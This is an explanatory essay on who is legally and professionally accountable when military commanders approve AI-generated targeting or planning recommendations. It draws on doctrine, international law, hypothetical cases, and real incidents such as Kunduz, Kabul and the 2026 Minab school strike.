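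This doctrine deals more directly with machine advice than any other American rule on AI. It says commanders are "responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of targeting in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool their staff uses. It also tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight." An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

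It would be hard to show that a commander had broken the instruction on over-reliance. A commander who approved forty recommendations in an hour could claim to have been cautious about each one. To test that claim, an investigator would need to know how many recommendations the commander had rejected, or what questions he or she had asked. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't require anyone to record this.

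A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move away from systems in which a human initiates actions, toward "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This shift raises a more basic problem for command accountability, which by custom attaches to a decision. When a human initiates the action, the commander approves a recommendation and answers for having approved it. When AI initiates it, the action may go ahead unless somebody stops it, so the commander might have to answer for not having noticed something in time. That duty is much harder to perform and to judge afterwards. The doctrine recognizes that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

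The Pentagon disputes the impression that it is removing people. An official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a fuller version of the same report. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the doctrine came from several years of work on lessons from exercises and wargames. The chapter also describes the future, so it isn't evidence that any headquarters works this way today.

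The doctrine is about targeting, so it gives no guidance to a logistics officer who asks a model to recommend a river crossing. This is a little strange, since the doctrine would at least have warned against relying too heavily on the model if the colonel had been choosing a bridge to destroy.

### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth gave the official position to the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. Lyngaas quotes him in the CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, must answer for using AI tools lawfully.

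This position has merit because it lets no one blame the computer, and it fits the older custom that a commander can't blame the staff either.

But Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions without explicitly limiting where AI can be used in the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth's statement would be accurate even if a staff let software find the targets, rank them, match each one to a weapon and write the recommendation, as long as a commander then approved it. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI-assisted decisions raises new questions about when and how often a human needs to be involved.

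General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said his command had built a system that could strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. One officer approving a thousand strikes a day without sleep would have about 86 seconds for each. Central Command has many officers to share the work, so the actual time per strike will be longer, but Hegseth's statement doesn't depend on how long it is.

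Both sides can be right because they are talking about different stages. In both versions of the mill bridge case, one where the captain did the analysis and one where the model did, a human made the decision and the four soldiers died.

### Allied rules

Britain's main policy, JSP 936 (*Dependable AI*), covers the Ministry of Defence's development and use of AI generally. It has the major defence organizations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to see that AI projects in their area follow the ministry's ethical principles. It also calls for a written ethical risk assessment. This officer could fairly be asked why a planning tool went into use with outdated bridge data, but wouldn't normally know that a particular major had used it.

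A training case comes closer to the colonel's situation. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, which its publishers created with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a hypothetical system that recommends tactical and strategic decisions to commanders. In the worst-case scenario, a commander launches a strike on a recommendation based on flawed data about civilian movements, and civilians die. The case raises the question of whether the commander or the developers should answer for the deaths.

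Its solution is to share accountability. Developers answer for the accuracy of the system, the military organization for training and guidelines, and commanders remain "ultimately accountable" for their actions. This is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't specify whom developers answer to or what happens to them if they fall short. A commander answers to a superior officer who can demand an explanation and end the commander's career, while a developer might answer only to a contract manager.

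The system in the case is also supposed to free up several staff officer posts. Those officers would otherwise have examined the recommendation before the commander saw it, yet the division of accountability does not include them. The software is meant to flag its own uncertainties instead, which helps only with the uncertainties its designers anticipated. The case is a discussion aid, not policy, and it doesn't replace the assessments that JSP 936 requires.

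Australia's 2025 policy settings for military AI are the most specific about who is accountable. They call for a named Accountable Officer and a document whenever accountability passes from one person to another, and they don't allow anyone to transfer it to a technology. The document is useful because officers change posts every few years. If the officer who looked after the bridge database had moved on in the spring, an investigator could check the documents to see who took over, or whether nobody had.

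The settings also mean that two people could be accountable, the officer named for the system and the commander who acts on its output. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a long paper on the legal control of AI agents, discusses the relationship between the Accountable Officer and the chain of command. It argues more generally that today's technical protocols can show that somebody authorized a piece of software to act but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper promotes its authors' own remedy, a registry that ties each AI system to a legal person, and is mainly concerned with software that acts rather than advises. But a similar distinction applies to a staff tool, where the access log might prove that the major ran the query without showing who had to keep the ratings current.

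International texts are more general. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility, in wording close to the Pentagon's. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, puts military AI under a responsible human chain of command. It isn't legally binding, but it calls on states to train the people who use AI systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias. This provision is unusually close to the colonel's problem, although approving the use of a system is different from approving its recommendations.

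### Where advice falls between the rules

| Rule | Who answers | For what | Staff advice | Record or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon, and senior officials who review it | Careful and lawful use, design, testing, training | Excluded unless it is part of a weapon system | Test results, legal reviews and approvals; no penalty of its own |
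| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | All personnel | Developing, deploying and using AI | Covered | Auditable data and design documents; no penalty |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Commanders, directors and agency heads | Speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties | Covered by the testing duty, which names no individual | Reporting rules to follow; contract termination for suppliers |
| Targeting doctrine (2026) | Commanders | Priorities, effects, timing and lawfulness | Covered for targeting only | None reported |
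| British JSP 936 | Responsible AI Senior Officers | Following the ethical principles | Covered | Ethical risk assessment |
| Australian settings (2025) | A named Accountable Officer | The AI assigned to that officer | Covered if the tool has such an officer | A document for each transfer |
| NATO principles (2021) | Humans, unspecified | Developing and using AI | Covered in general terms | None |
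| Political Declaration (2023) | States, through a human chain of command | Responsible military use | Covered in general terms | None; not binding |

All of these rules keep responsibility with people, and none allows a commander to transfer it to software. They also rely heavily on "appropriate" and related terms, so the same text can apply to a drone pilot and a payroll clerk but gives neither much guidance.

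The rules in the table tend to single out the officials who field a system and the commander who uses it. The major, who comes between them, appears only as one of "all personnel." No rule expressly requires him to tell the colonel that a model wrote the recommendation, or to list what he didn't check. Any obligation to do so would come from the ordinary duties of accuracy and candor. The Pentagon has been more exact about programmers. Under a September 2026 instruction, they remain fully accountable for code that AI writes for them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

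The ordinary duties are arguably enough to hold the major accountable after the bridge fails. If he was careless, Article 92 already applies to him, whatever software he used. No army has a special regulation on advice prepared with a spreadsheet, and a rule for each new tool would soon be out of date. The ordinary duties are less suited to preventing the failure, because they assume that somebody on the staff has the job of checking the bridge record. When the model did the analysis, nobody had that job, and the major might reasonably have believed that whoever installed the system had taken care of it.

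Commanders can already divide duties among their staff, so the colonel can act before Washington settles this. A one-page standing order could make a particular officer responsible for the bridge data and require the engineers to send that officer every new inspection report. If the convoy then crossed the mill bridge on a rating from before the flood, the general would know which officer to question after the colonel.

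## When is the commander who signs legally liable?

The general could remove the colonel over the mill bridge without proving that anyone broke a law, but a criminal court needs an offense. The colonel's own approval of the recommendation might be criminal. If someone under the colonel's command committed a crime that the colonel failed to prevent or punish, the doctrine of superior responsibility could also apply. Writers on AI and war crimes often turn to this doctrine, although it is meant for commanders who stood by while others acted, rather than those who acted themselves by signing a recommendation.

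The law of war has few rules on how an army moves its own ammunition, so most of the law on a commander's liability needs a different example. Suppose the same brigade also uses its AI decision support system to find targets. The system recommends a strike on an old dairy outside a town. The enemy once stored rockets in the building. The major submits the recommendation and the colonel approves it. But the enemy has since moved the rockets out, and a charity has opened a clinic there. The strike kills nineteen patients and nurses.

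### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. Lawyers call such checks, along with choosing weapons and tactics that spare civilians, feasible precautions. The colonel decided on the attack and the major arguably planned it, so the duty to verify may well cover both.

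The United States never ratified the protocol, but Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, reports that it accepts the general rule of precautions as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The American version of the rule is looser than some others. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, writes that Australia, France and the Netherlands are among the countries that expect accurate intelligence on protected buildings and civilian routines before an attack. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, people using force are to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones in good faith, using the information available to them at the time.

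"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty grows with the time and equipment available. A dairy doesn't move, so if the brigade had a drone free that afternoon, it could have looked at the building first. That might not have been possible with a rocket crew about to fire. What is feasible also depends on rank. The captain can look up a record and the colonel can send the drone, but only a much higher headquarters can keep a whole target database current.

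Commanders who strike from a distance have to rely on intelligence staffs, but they must still assess how reliable the intelligence is. Natali Gbele makes this point in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) and argues that if an AI system filtered or classified the intelligence, commanders must also assess the system. She adds that putting a human at the end of the process is not enough if nobody has properly validated the earlier steps. This is her reading of Article 57, not a court's, but it is a modest one, because it would be odd to require commanders to consider whether an informant is usually right but not whether a model is.

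The colonel should know roughly how often the system has mistaken ordinary buildings for rocket stores and how old its pictures are, but doesn't need to understand neural networks. Software may even raise the standard, because it makes more checks feasible. A small staff can't compare every target with last week's imagery by hand, but if the system can do it in seconds, leaving that function switched off is hard to excuse. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that failing to set up such a system to catch outdated data would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

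A breach of Article 57 makes the state legally responsible, but it doesn't by itself make the colonel a war criminal. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure can be evidence of the state of mind that a war crime requires.

### The rule against hindsight

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic commanded the German forces retreating through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he had the inhabitants evacuated and ordered his men to destroy their houses, but the pursuit never came. In 1948, in the Hostages case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction, though it convicted him of others. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but they held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to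 Rendulic at the time.

This rule doesn't excuse every sincere mistake. The tribunal expected a commander to weigh the relevant factors and possibilities before deciding, and later courts have asked what a reasonable person in the commander's place would have concluded. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

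AI makes it harder to decide what information was available. Rendulic had his staff's reports, while the colonel has a system that may hold millions of records, one of which could be the charity's notice that it has opened a clinic. If nobody on the staff has seen the notice, a sensible test of whether the colonel had that information would be whether reasonable use of the system would have turned it up. If a single query about the dairy would have done so, the colonel can't claim ignorance just because the model's summary left the clinic out. The colonel can probably claim ignorance if finding the notice would have taken a search that no competent officer would have thought to run.

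An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, considers a commander who acts on an AI-written recommendation in a process that takes less than 90 seconds. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard applies to that commander.

### Mistake of fact and the dispute over recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, crimes in the Statute require intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. The colonel meant to hit the dairy, and did, but believed it was a rocket store. Under Article 32, such a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime.

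Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether an operator who relied on faulty AI intelligence made a reasonable mistake of fact. The text of Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. A colonel who really believed the building was a dairy, however foolishly, didn't know it was a clinic. Reasonableness matters mostly as evidence, because judges will find it harder to believe that the colonel held an absurd belief.

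Recklessness would be easier to prove. A reckless commander doesn't know that the building is a clinic but sees a serious risk that it is, and attacks anyway without good reason. Kumar cites authorities that treat this as enough for a war crime. The ICRC's study of customary law defines "willfully" to include recklessness, the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took the same view in 1999, and the Galić judgment held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. But the ICC has read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, notably in its 2014 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, and Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that recklessness is usually not enough for many international crimes. The American military also takes "willfully" to mean intentionally or deliberately.

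Much of this dispute arises because different courts apply different texts. The Yugoslav tribunal was interpreting "wilful," the word in Additional Protocol I, while the ICC must apply its own Statute. On the same facts, the colonel could be guilty under one court's law but not the other's. Kumar points out that the narrower American reading would not shield anyone from international criminal responsibility. That is correct, but it matters only if an international or foreign court can obtain custody of the accused.

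In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, apparently because of outdated target data. Experts have disagreed about the state of mind of those responsible. Bo considers the failure of precautions so obvious that they could hardly deny that they either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that an error based on outdated database entries falls well short of intent if nobody involved knew that the building was a school.

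Just Security's argument is stronger on the facts known so far. A person has to have thought of a risk to accept it consciously, and a terrible organizational failure may involve dozens of people who never did. Decision support can make this more common. At the mill bridge, nobody saw the survey's date when the model did the analysis, so nobody could have consciously disregarded it.

### Dereliction of duty

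American prosecutors can avoid most of these difficulties by charging the colonel under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. They must show that the colonel had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect. They don't have to prove that the colonel meant to hit a clinic. Just Security describes Article 92 as a more realistic basis than the Rome Statute for holding individuals accountable for a strike like the one at Minab.

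It also fits American practice. Kumar cites Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, who explains that the United States ordinarily charges its own troops with offenses under the Code rather than violations of the law of war. The Code contains no specific list of war crimes, and Cox thinks murder and manslaughter are a poor fit for targeting. Dereliction fits better, but it can seem a very minor charge for nineteen deaths.

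People other than the commander can also face the charge. Just Security suggests that someone who failed to update the data could, if investigators can tie the failure to that person. They would first need to find that the person had a duty, which can come from an order as well as a regulation. A standing order that made one officer responsible for the dates of target images, like the one for the bridge data, would create a duty that a court-martial could enforce. Without such an order, the defense could argue that nobody had that job.

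The colonel might instead claim ineptitude, which American military law distinguishes from neglect. A person who honestly tried but wasn't up to the task is not derelict. If the Army gave the colonel a targeting system but no training in how it fails, the colonel could claim to have questioned its recommendation as well as he or she knew how. Better training would weaken this defense.

### Superior responsibility from Yamashita to the Rome Statute

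In 1945, Japanese troops under General Tomoyuki Yamashita killed large numbers of civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops, though nobody proved that he had ordered the killings. He replied that American attacks had broken his communications and that he hadn't known about the killings. The commission sentenced him to death. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene in 1946, leaving it unclear how much a commander had to know to be liable.

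Courts and treaties have set different standards for when a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes. In the High Command case at Nuremberg, an American tribunal required a personal dereliction, such as a failure to supervise that amounted to criminal negligence. In 1971, at the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that it had to find actual knowledge to convict, and the jury acquitted him. Additional Protocol I took a middle position in 1977, covering superiors who knew of a crime or had information that should have let them conclude it was happening.

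*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out the three elements of the modern doctrine of command responsibility. There must be a superior–subordinate relationship. The superior must have known of the subordinate's crime, or have been at fault for not knowing. And the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or see that it was punished. The relationship depends on "effective control," which the ICC has defined as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. A formally appointed commander whose troops ignore every order may therefore lack effective control.

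Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he or she "should have known" about the crime. For a civilian superior, prosecutors have to show that the superior knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. In its discussion of Minab, Just Security applies the civilian test to military commanders, which makes Article 28 look harder to satisfy than it is.

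The doctrine appeals to writers on AI because of its "should have known" standard. A prosecutor who must prove that the colonel intended to attack civilians will probably lose the dairy case, but one who only has to prove that the colonel was careless about what the system was doing might win. However, the doctrine applies only if the colonel was the superior of someone who committed a crime.

### Can a model be a subordinate?

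Scharf and Bazzy argue that courts should treat AI decision support systems as "digital subordinates." They point out that commanders have traditionally had a duty to train their troops, to intervene before they break the law, and to discipline them afterwards. For software, training means designing, testing and correcting the system in line with the law of war, and intervening means monitoring it and being ready to override it. They concede that nobody can discipline a model, so they shift this duty to the people behind it.

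They would then apply the "should have known" standard to the commander's supervision of the system. A colonel who never asked for the test results couldn't use that ignorance as a defense. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because each controls some layer of the system. They think courts could do all this by interpreting existing law, which matters to them because they doubt governments would agree to a new treaty. Some experts also fear that negotiating one could weaken the existing rules.

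Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system that reportedly scored people in Gaza for resemblance to militants. According to the press accounts they rely on, Israeli analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each name, though about one in ten was wrong. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts of how it used the system. If the accounts are accurate, holding only the analysts accountable would miss the commanders who approved the procedure, as Scharf and Bazzy say.

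Spadaro had already rejected this kind of argument for autonomous weapons. She maintains that effective control is control over people, which differs in kind from control over a tool. Many of the signs of effective control that the ICC has listed, such as the power to promote, discipline and investigate, make sense only for humans. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) had argued the opposite in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. In Spadaro's summary, a commander can withdraw or replace an autonomous system, change its operations or confine it to an area, and they think this resembles control over soldiers. She answers that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they have.

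A bigger obstacle is that a superior's liability depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine can't have the intent that the crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias think it's enough for the machine to carry out the physical act, such as attacking civilians, because a superior can sometimes be liable even when a human subordinate has an excuse. Spadaro replies that human subordinates rarely have an excuse, whereas machines never form intent.

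Command responsibility fits decision support even less well than it fits the autonomous weapons these scholars were debating. An autonomous weapon carries out an attack, but the targeting system only recommended a strike on the dairy, which would not have happened without the colonel's approval. Even if a court accepted everything that Buchan and Tsagourias argue, the colonel could not have failed to prevent an attack by the model, because the attack was the colonel's own decision.

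Extending superior responsibility to developers raises a separate problem. An engineer at the company that built the software has some power over thousands of decisions through its design, but can't order the brigade to hold fire and may never hear of the strike. Judges might also hesitate to extend the doctrine themselves. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and the same caution would probably apply to superior responsibility, even though it is a form of liability and not a crime.

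Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans who knowingly rely on it as accessories. They base it on the Katanga case, in which the ICC convicted Katanga, who had helped supply a militia with weapons, of contributing to the crimes it committed in the village of Bogoro. But the provision the court applied covers contributions to crimes by a group of *persons* acting with a common purpose, and Katanga knew that the fighters meant to attack civilians. A model that mistakes a clinic for a rocket store has no such purpose. The proposal works much better if the people around the model share a criminal plan, but in that case the prosecutor doesn't need to treat the model as a co-perpetrator.

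To address the problem of proof, Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would presume that commanders who authorize high-risk decision support, or fail to prevent its use, are reckless unless they can show due diligence. This would encourage commanders to keep good records, and they can explain how they used a system better than a prosecutor can. At the ICC, however, the accused has a right not to face any reversal of the burden of proof, and the presumption would achieve little for crimes that require more than recklessness.

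Scharf and Bazzy's three duties are still useful even if the law does not treat software as a digital subordinate. Commanders should know how a system was tested, be able to overrule it, and find out who was at fault when it fails. A court could treat these duties as part of taking feasible precautions, or treat neglecting them as dereliction. The colonel could then be held liable for his or her own conduct.

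### The dairy in three versions

How these rules apply to the colonel depends heavily on what he or she knew when approving the strike.

| | No sign of error | Displayed warning ignored | Known error rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Probably met | Probably breached | Breached if feasible checks would have caught many errors |
| War crime requiring intent and knowledge | No | Unlikely | Unlikely for a single strike |
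| War crime if recklessness is enough | No | Possible if the colonel read the warning | Possible |
| Dereliction of duty | No | Likely | Depends on who approved the practice |
| Superior responsibility | No | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | More likely to apply to the general |

In the first version, the charity moved in the night before. The system showed pictures from that morning with trucks outside the dairy, and the major had an analyst examine them. The trucks were delivering beds, but from the air they looked like the ones that used to carry rockets. The building wasn't on the list of protected sites. The colonel asked how old the pictures were, got a correct answer and approved the recommendation. The colonel made a mistake of fact after a reasonable check, and no subordinate committed a crime that the colonel could be held responsible for.

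In the second version, the clinic has been open for months. The recommendation carries a yellow banner warning that the latest image of the dairy is fourteen months old. The colonel reads the banner and has time to send an available drone, but approves the recommendation anyway. This looks like a clear breach of the duty to verify, and the obvious charge is dereliction.

A war crime is harder to prove. The colonel could see from the banner that the brigade didn't know what was in the building, but not that there was a clinic. At the ICC, that difference would probably prevent a conviction. Where recklessness is enough for a conviction, prosecutors would argue that the colonel took a serious and pointless risk with civilian lives. The defense might answer that the same banner appeared on half of all recommendations and that nearly all of those targets turned out to be genuine. This defense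 would be much weaker if the banner had read "possible clinic."

If the colonel never read the banner, the charge of recklessness is also weaker, because he or she wasn't consciously taking the risk. It seems perverse that a commander who reads warnings should be in more legal danger than one who doesn't. A charge of dereliction partly corrects this, because the colonel should have read the banner.

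Superior responsibility could matter here if a human subordinate was at fault. Suppose the major had learned about the clinic and hidden it because he wanted the strike to go ahead. He would have deliberately used the colonel's approval to attack civilians. A prosecutor could then ask whether the colonel should have known what the major was doing. The model's role would be incidental, because the major could have done the same with a paper map.

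In the third version, tests have shown that one in ten of the system's targets is civilian. The colonel knows this and approves the system's recommendations without checking them individually. The dairy is one of 200 strikes that month. Any single target is probably military, so it is difficult to show that the colonel knew this one was civilian. But the colonel should expect about twenty of the month's targets to be civilian, and if the errors are independent, the chance that none are is less than one in a billion. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel was aware that civilian buildings would be hit "in the ordinary course of events," which is how Article 30 describes knowledge of a consequence.

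That argument is too broad on its own. Human analysts also make mistakes, and any commander in a long campaign can be practically certain that some strikes will go wrong. Knowing this and continuing to fight can't by itself be a crime. The colonel's position is worse because the brigade could have reduced the errors with little effort. If a ten-minute check would have caught fifteen of the twenty, and the brigade had the time, the colonel chose to accept fifteen needless attacks on civilian buildings. If human analysts would have made just as many errors and no feasible check would have helped, the case that the colonel was reckless is much weaker.

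In this version, the general could be liable under superior responsibility if the colonel's practice was criminal and the general knew or should have known about it and did nothing. The doctrine requires both the superior and the subordinate to be human, as they are here. If the general ordered brigades to skip the checks, it would be more natural to prosecute the general for that order.

### Accountable but not guilty

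Even in the first version, where the colonel has committed no crime, the colonel must explain to the general why nineteen people died in a clinic and could lose command of the brigade. The general only has to decide whether to keep trusting the colonel with it. A court can convict only if the offense existed in law before the strike and the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the colonel committed it, which usually includes proving the colonel's state of mind.

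The general can also use hindsight where a court can't. An error that no one could reasonably have foreseen may still show that the brigade's checks are too weak or that the colonel is slow to fix them. The general could remove the colonel from command on that basis, since command is a position of trust that nobody has a right to keep. It would be wrong to imprison someone for it, because a conviction condemns a person for their own fault. Spadaro notes that James Kraska has proposed a broader command accountability for AI weapons that includes administrative as well as criminal measures.

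The same applies to mistakes made without AI. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, explains that accidents involving military AI are not war crimes when the humans had no intent or knowledge. Heller answers by comparing these accidents with human mistakes. If the captain had looked at the trucks and wrongly concluded that they were carrying rockets, nobody would have committed a war crime either.

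Criminal law plays an even smaller part in the mill bridge case. Sending the convoy wasn't an attack, so the duty to verify targets doesn't apply, and the dead were the brigade's own soldiers. A court-martial could consider dereliction or, if the carelessness was bad enough, manslaughter. But the colonel had asked about the bridge and had good reason to trust the major's answer, so prosecutors would have a weak case, and the colonel would probably answer only to the general.

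## Who was held to account when approved recommendations proved wrong?

When no court can convict the colonel, accountability depends on the general asking questions, so it matters whether generals do so in practice. American forces have investigated several approved attacks that killed civilians by mistake. The findings are at least partly public for an airliner that a cruiser shot down in 1988, a hospital that a gunship attacked in 2015 and a car that a drone hit in 2021, but not for the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Command accountability requires an explanation every time, but punishment depends on what the explanation reveals, so a case can satisfy the norm even if nobody is punished.

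### The airliner, the hospital and the car

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from an Iranian airport and flew toward the ship. Sailors told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and that it was descending. It was actually Iran Air Flight 655, climbing along a commercial route. Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire. Less agreed, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board, according to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation.

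Fogarty examined data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed that the aircraft had been climbing all along. The crew had misread a correct display. Fogarty blamed stress and an expectation of attack so strong that sailors unconsciously fitted the data to it. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and Fogarty found the decision reasonable given what the crew had told him. He recommended no discipline. The head of Central Command wanted a mild letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defense, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. In 1990 the Navy awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship.

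Like the colonel at the mill bridge, Rogers asked a trusted subordinate and got a wrong answer. The case also complicates the usual worry about automation bias, because the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied on the machine.

On the night of October 3, 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship were looking for an intelligence building that the Taliban had seized in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. When their aiming system pointed them at an empty field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. It was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). An American Special Forces officer on the ground approved the attack, although he couldn't see the building. The attack killed 42 people, according to MSF.

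The American military's investigation found that the crew had radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list of protected sites, but nobody there realized the coordinates matched. The investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not find that anyone had committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures ranging from retraining to removal from command. It prosecuted nobody, and MSF complained that the penalties were too light for the harm done.

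On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, analysts were watching for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected to carry the next bomb. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had loaded probably held water. The commander of a strike cell approved a missile launch that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as the Pentagon later admitted.

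General Frank McKenzie, then the head of Central Command, accepted responsibility in keeping with the norm, saying, "I am fully responsible for this strike and this tragic outcome." Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found that nobody had broken the law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and another senior commander whether to discipline anyone. They recommended against it and Austin agreed, so nobody was disciplined, including McKenzie.

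Part of the reason the Kunduz inquiry led to discipline and the Kabul inquiry didn't may be that the errors at Kunduz were easier to attribute to individuals. Somebody should have loaded the list of protected sites, and somebody at headquarters should have compared the coordinates with it. In Kabul, a group of analysts had gradually convinced themselves of a wrong interpretation of what a man was doing that day, and nobody had obviously skipped a step. If that is right, people who share a mistaken interpretation are less likely to be punished than people who miss an item on a checklist, even if the results are equally bad.

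In 2022 the Pentagon tried to fix the process by setting up a program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which included "red teams" to challenge the identification of a target before a strike. It's reasonable to fix the process that led to an honest mistake instead of punishing the people who made it, as long as the fix lasts.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the Minab prosecutor's early April count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media put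 the number at 168, according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), and Just Security gives at least 165.

The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are unnamed officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The inquiry's report is still secret, so outsiders can't tell what the officials left out or whether they stressed some failures over others.

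Other evidence supports their account of the basic error. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the building a military target because of that history, according to Just Security. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings next to a soccer pitch.

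Bloomberg reported in June that at least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and had logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. As with the engineers' new rating for the mill bridge, someone found the error, but the people who relied on the old record never saw the correction.

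The officials put much of the blame on haste. The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. The officials said that Maven, the software that merges the military's data and helps rank targets, cut much of this work to several minutes. The school was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

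By February 2026 the record had been out of date for about nine years, and the analyst's note was more than six years old. The military had plenty of time to correct the record, so haste can't explain why it was wrong, though it may explain why nobody caught the error at the end. Even that is uncertain, because the officials haven't said whether staff used to compare each target with recent images during the hours that Maven saved.

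The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the terms of the contract.

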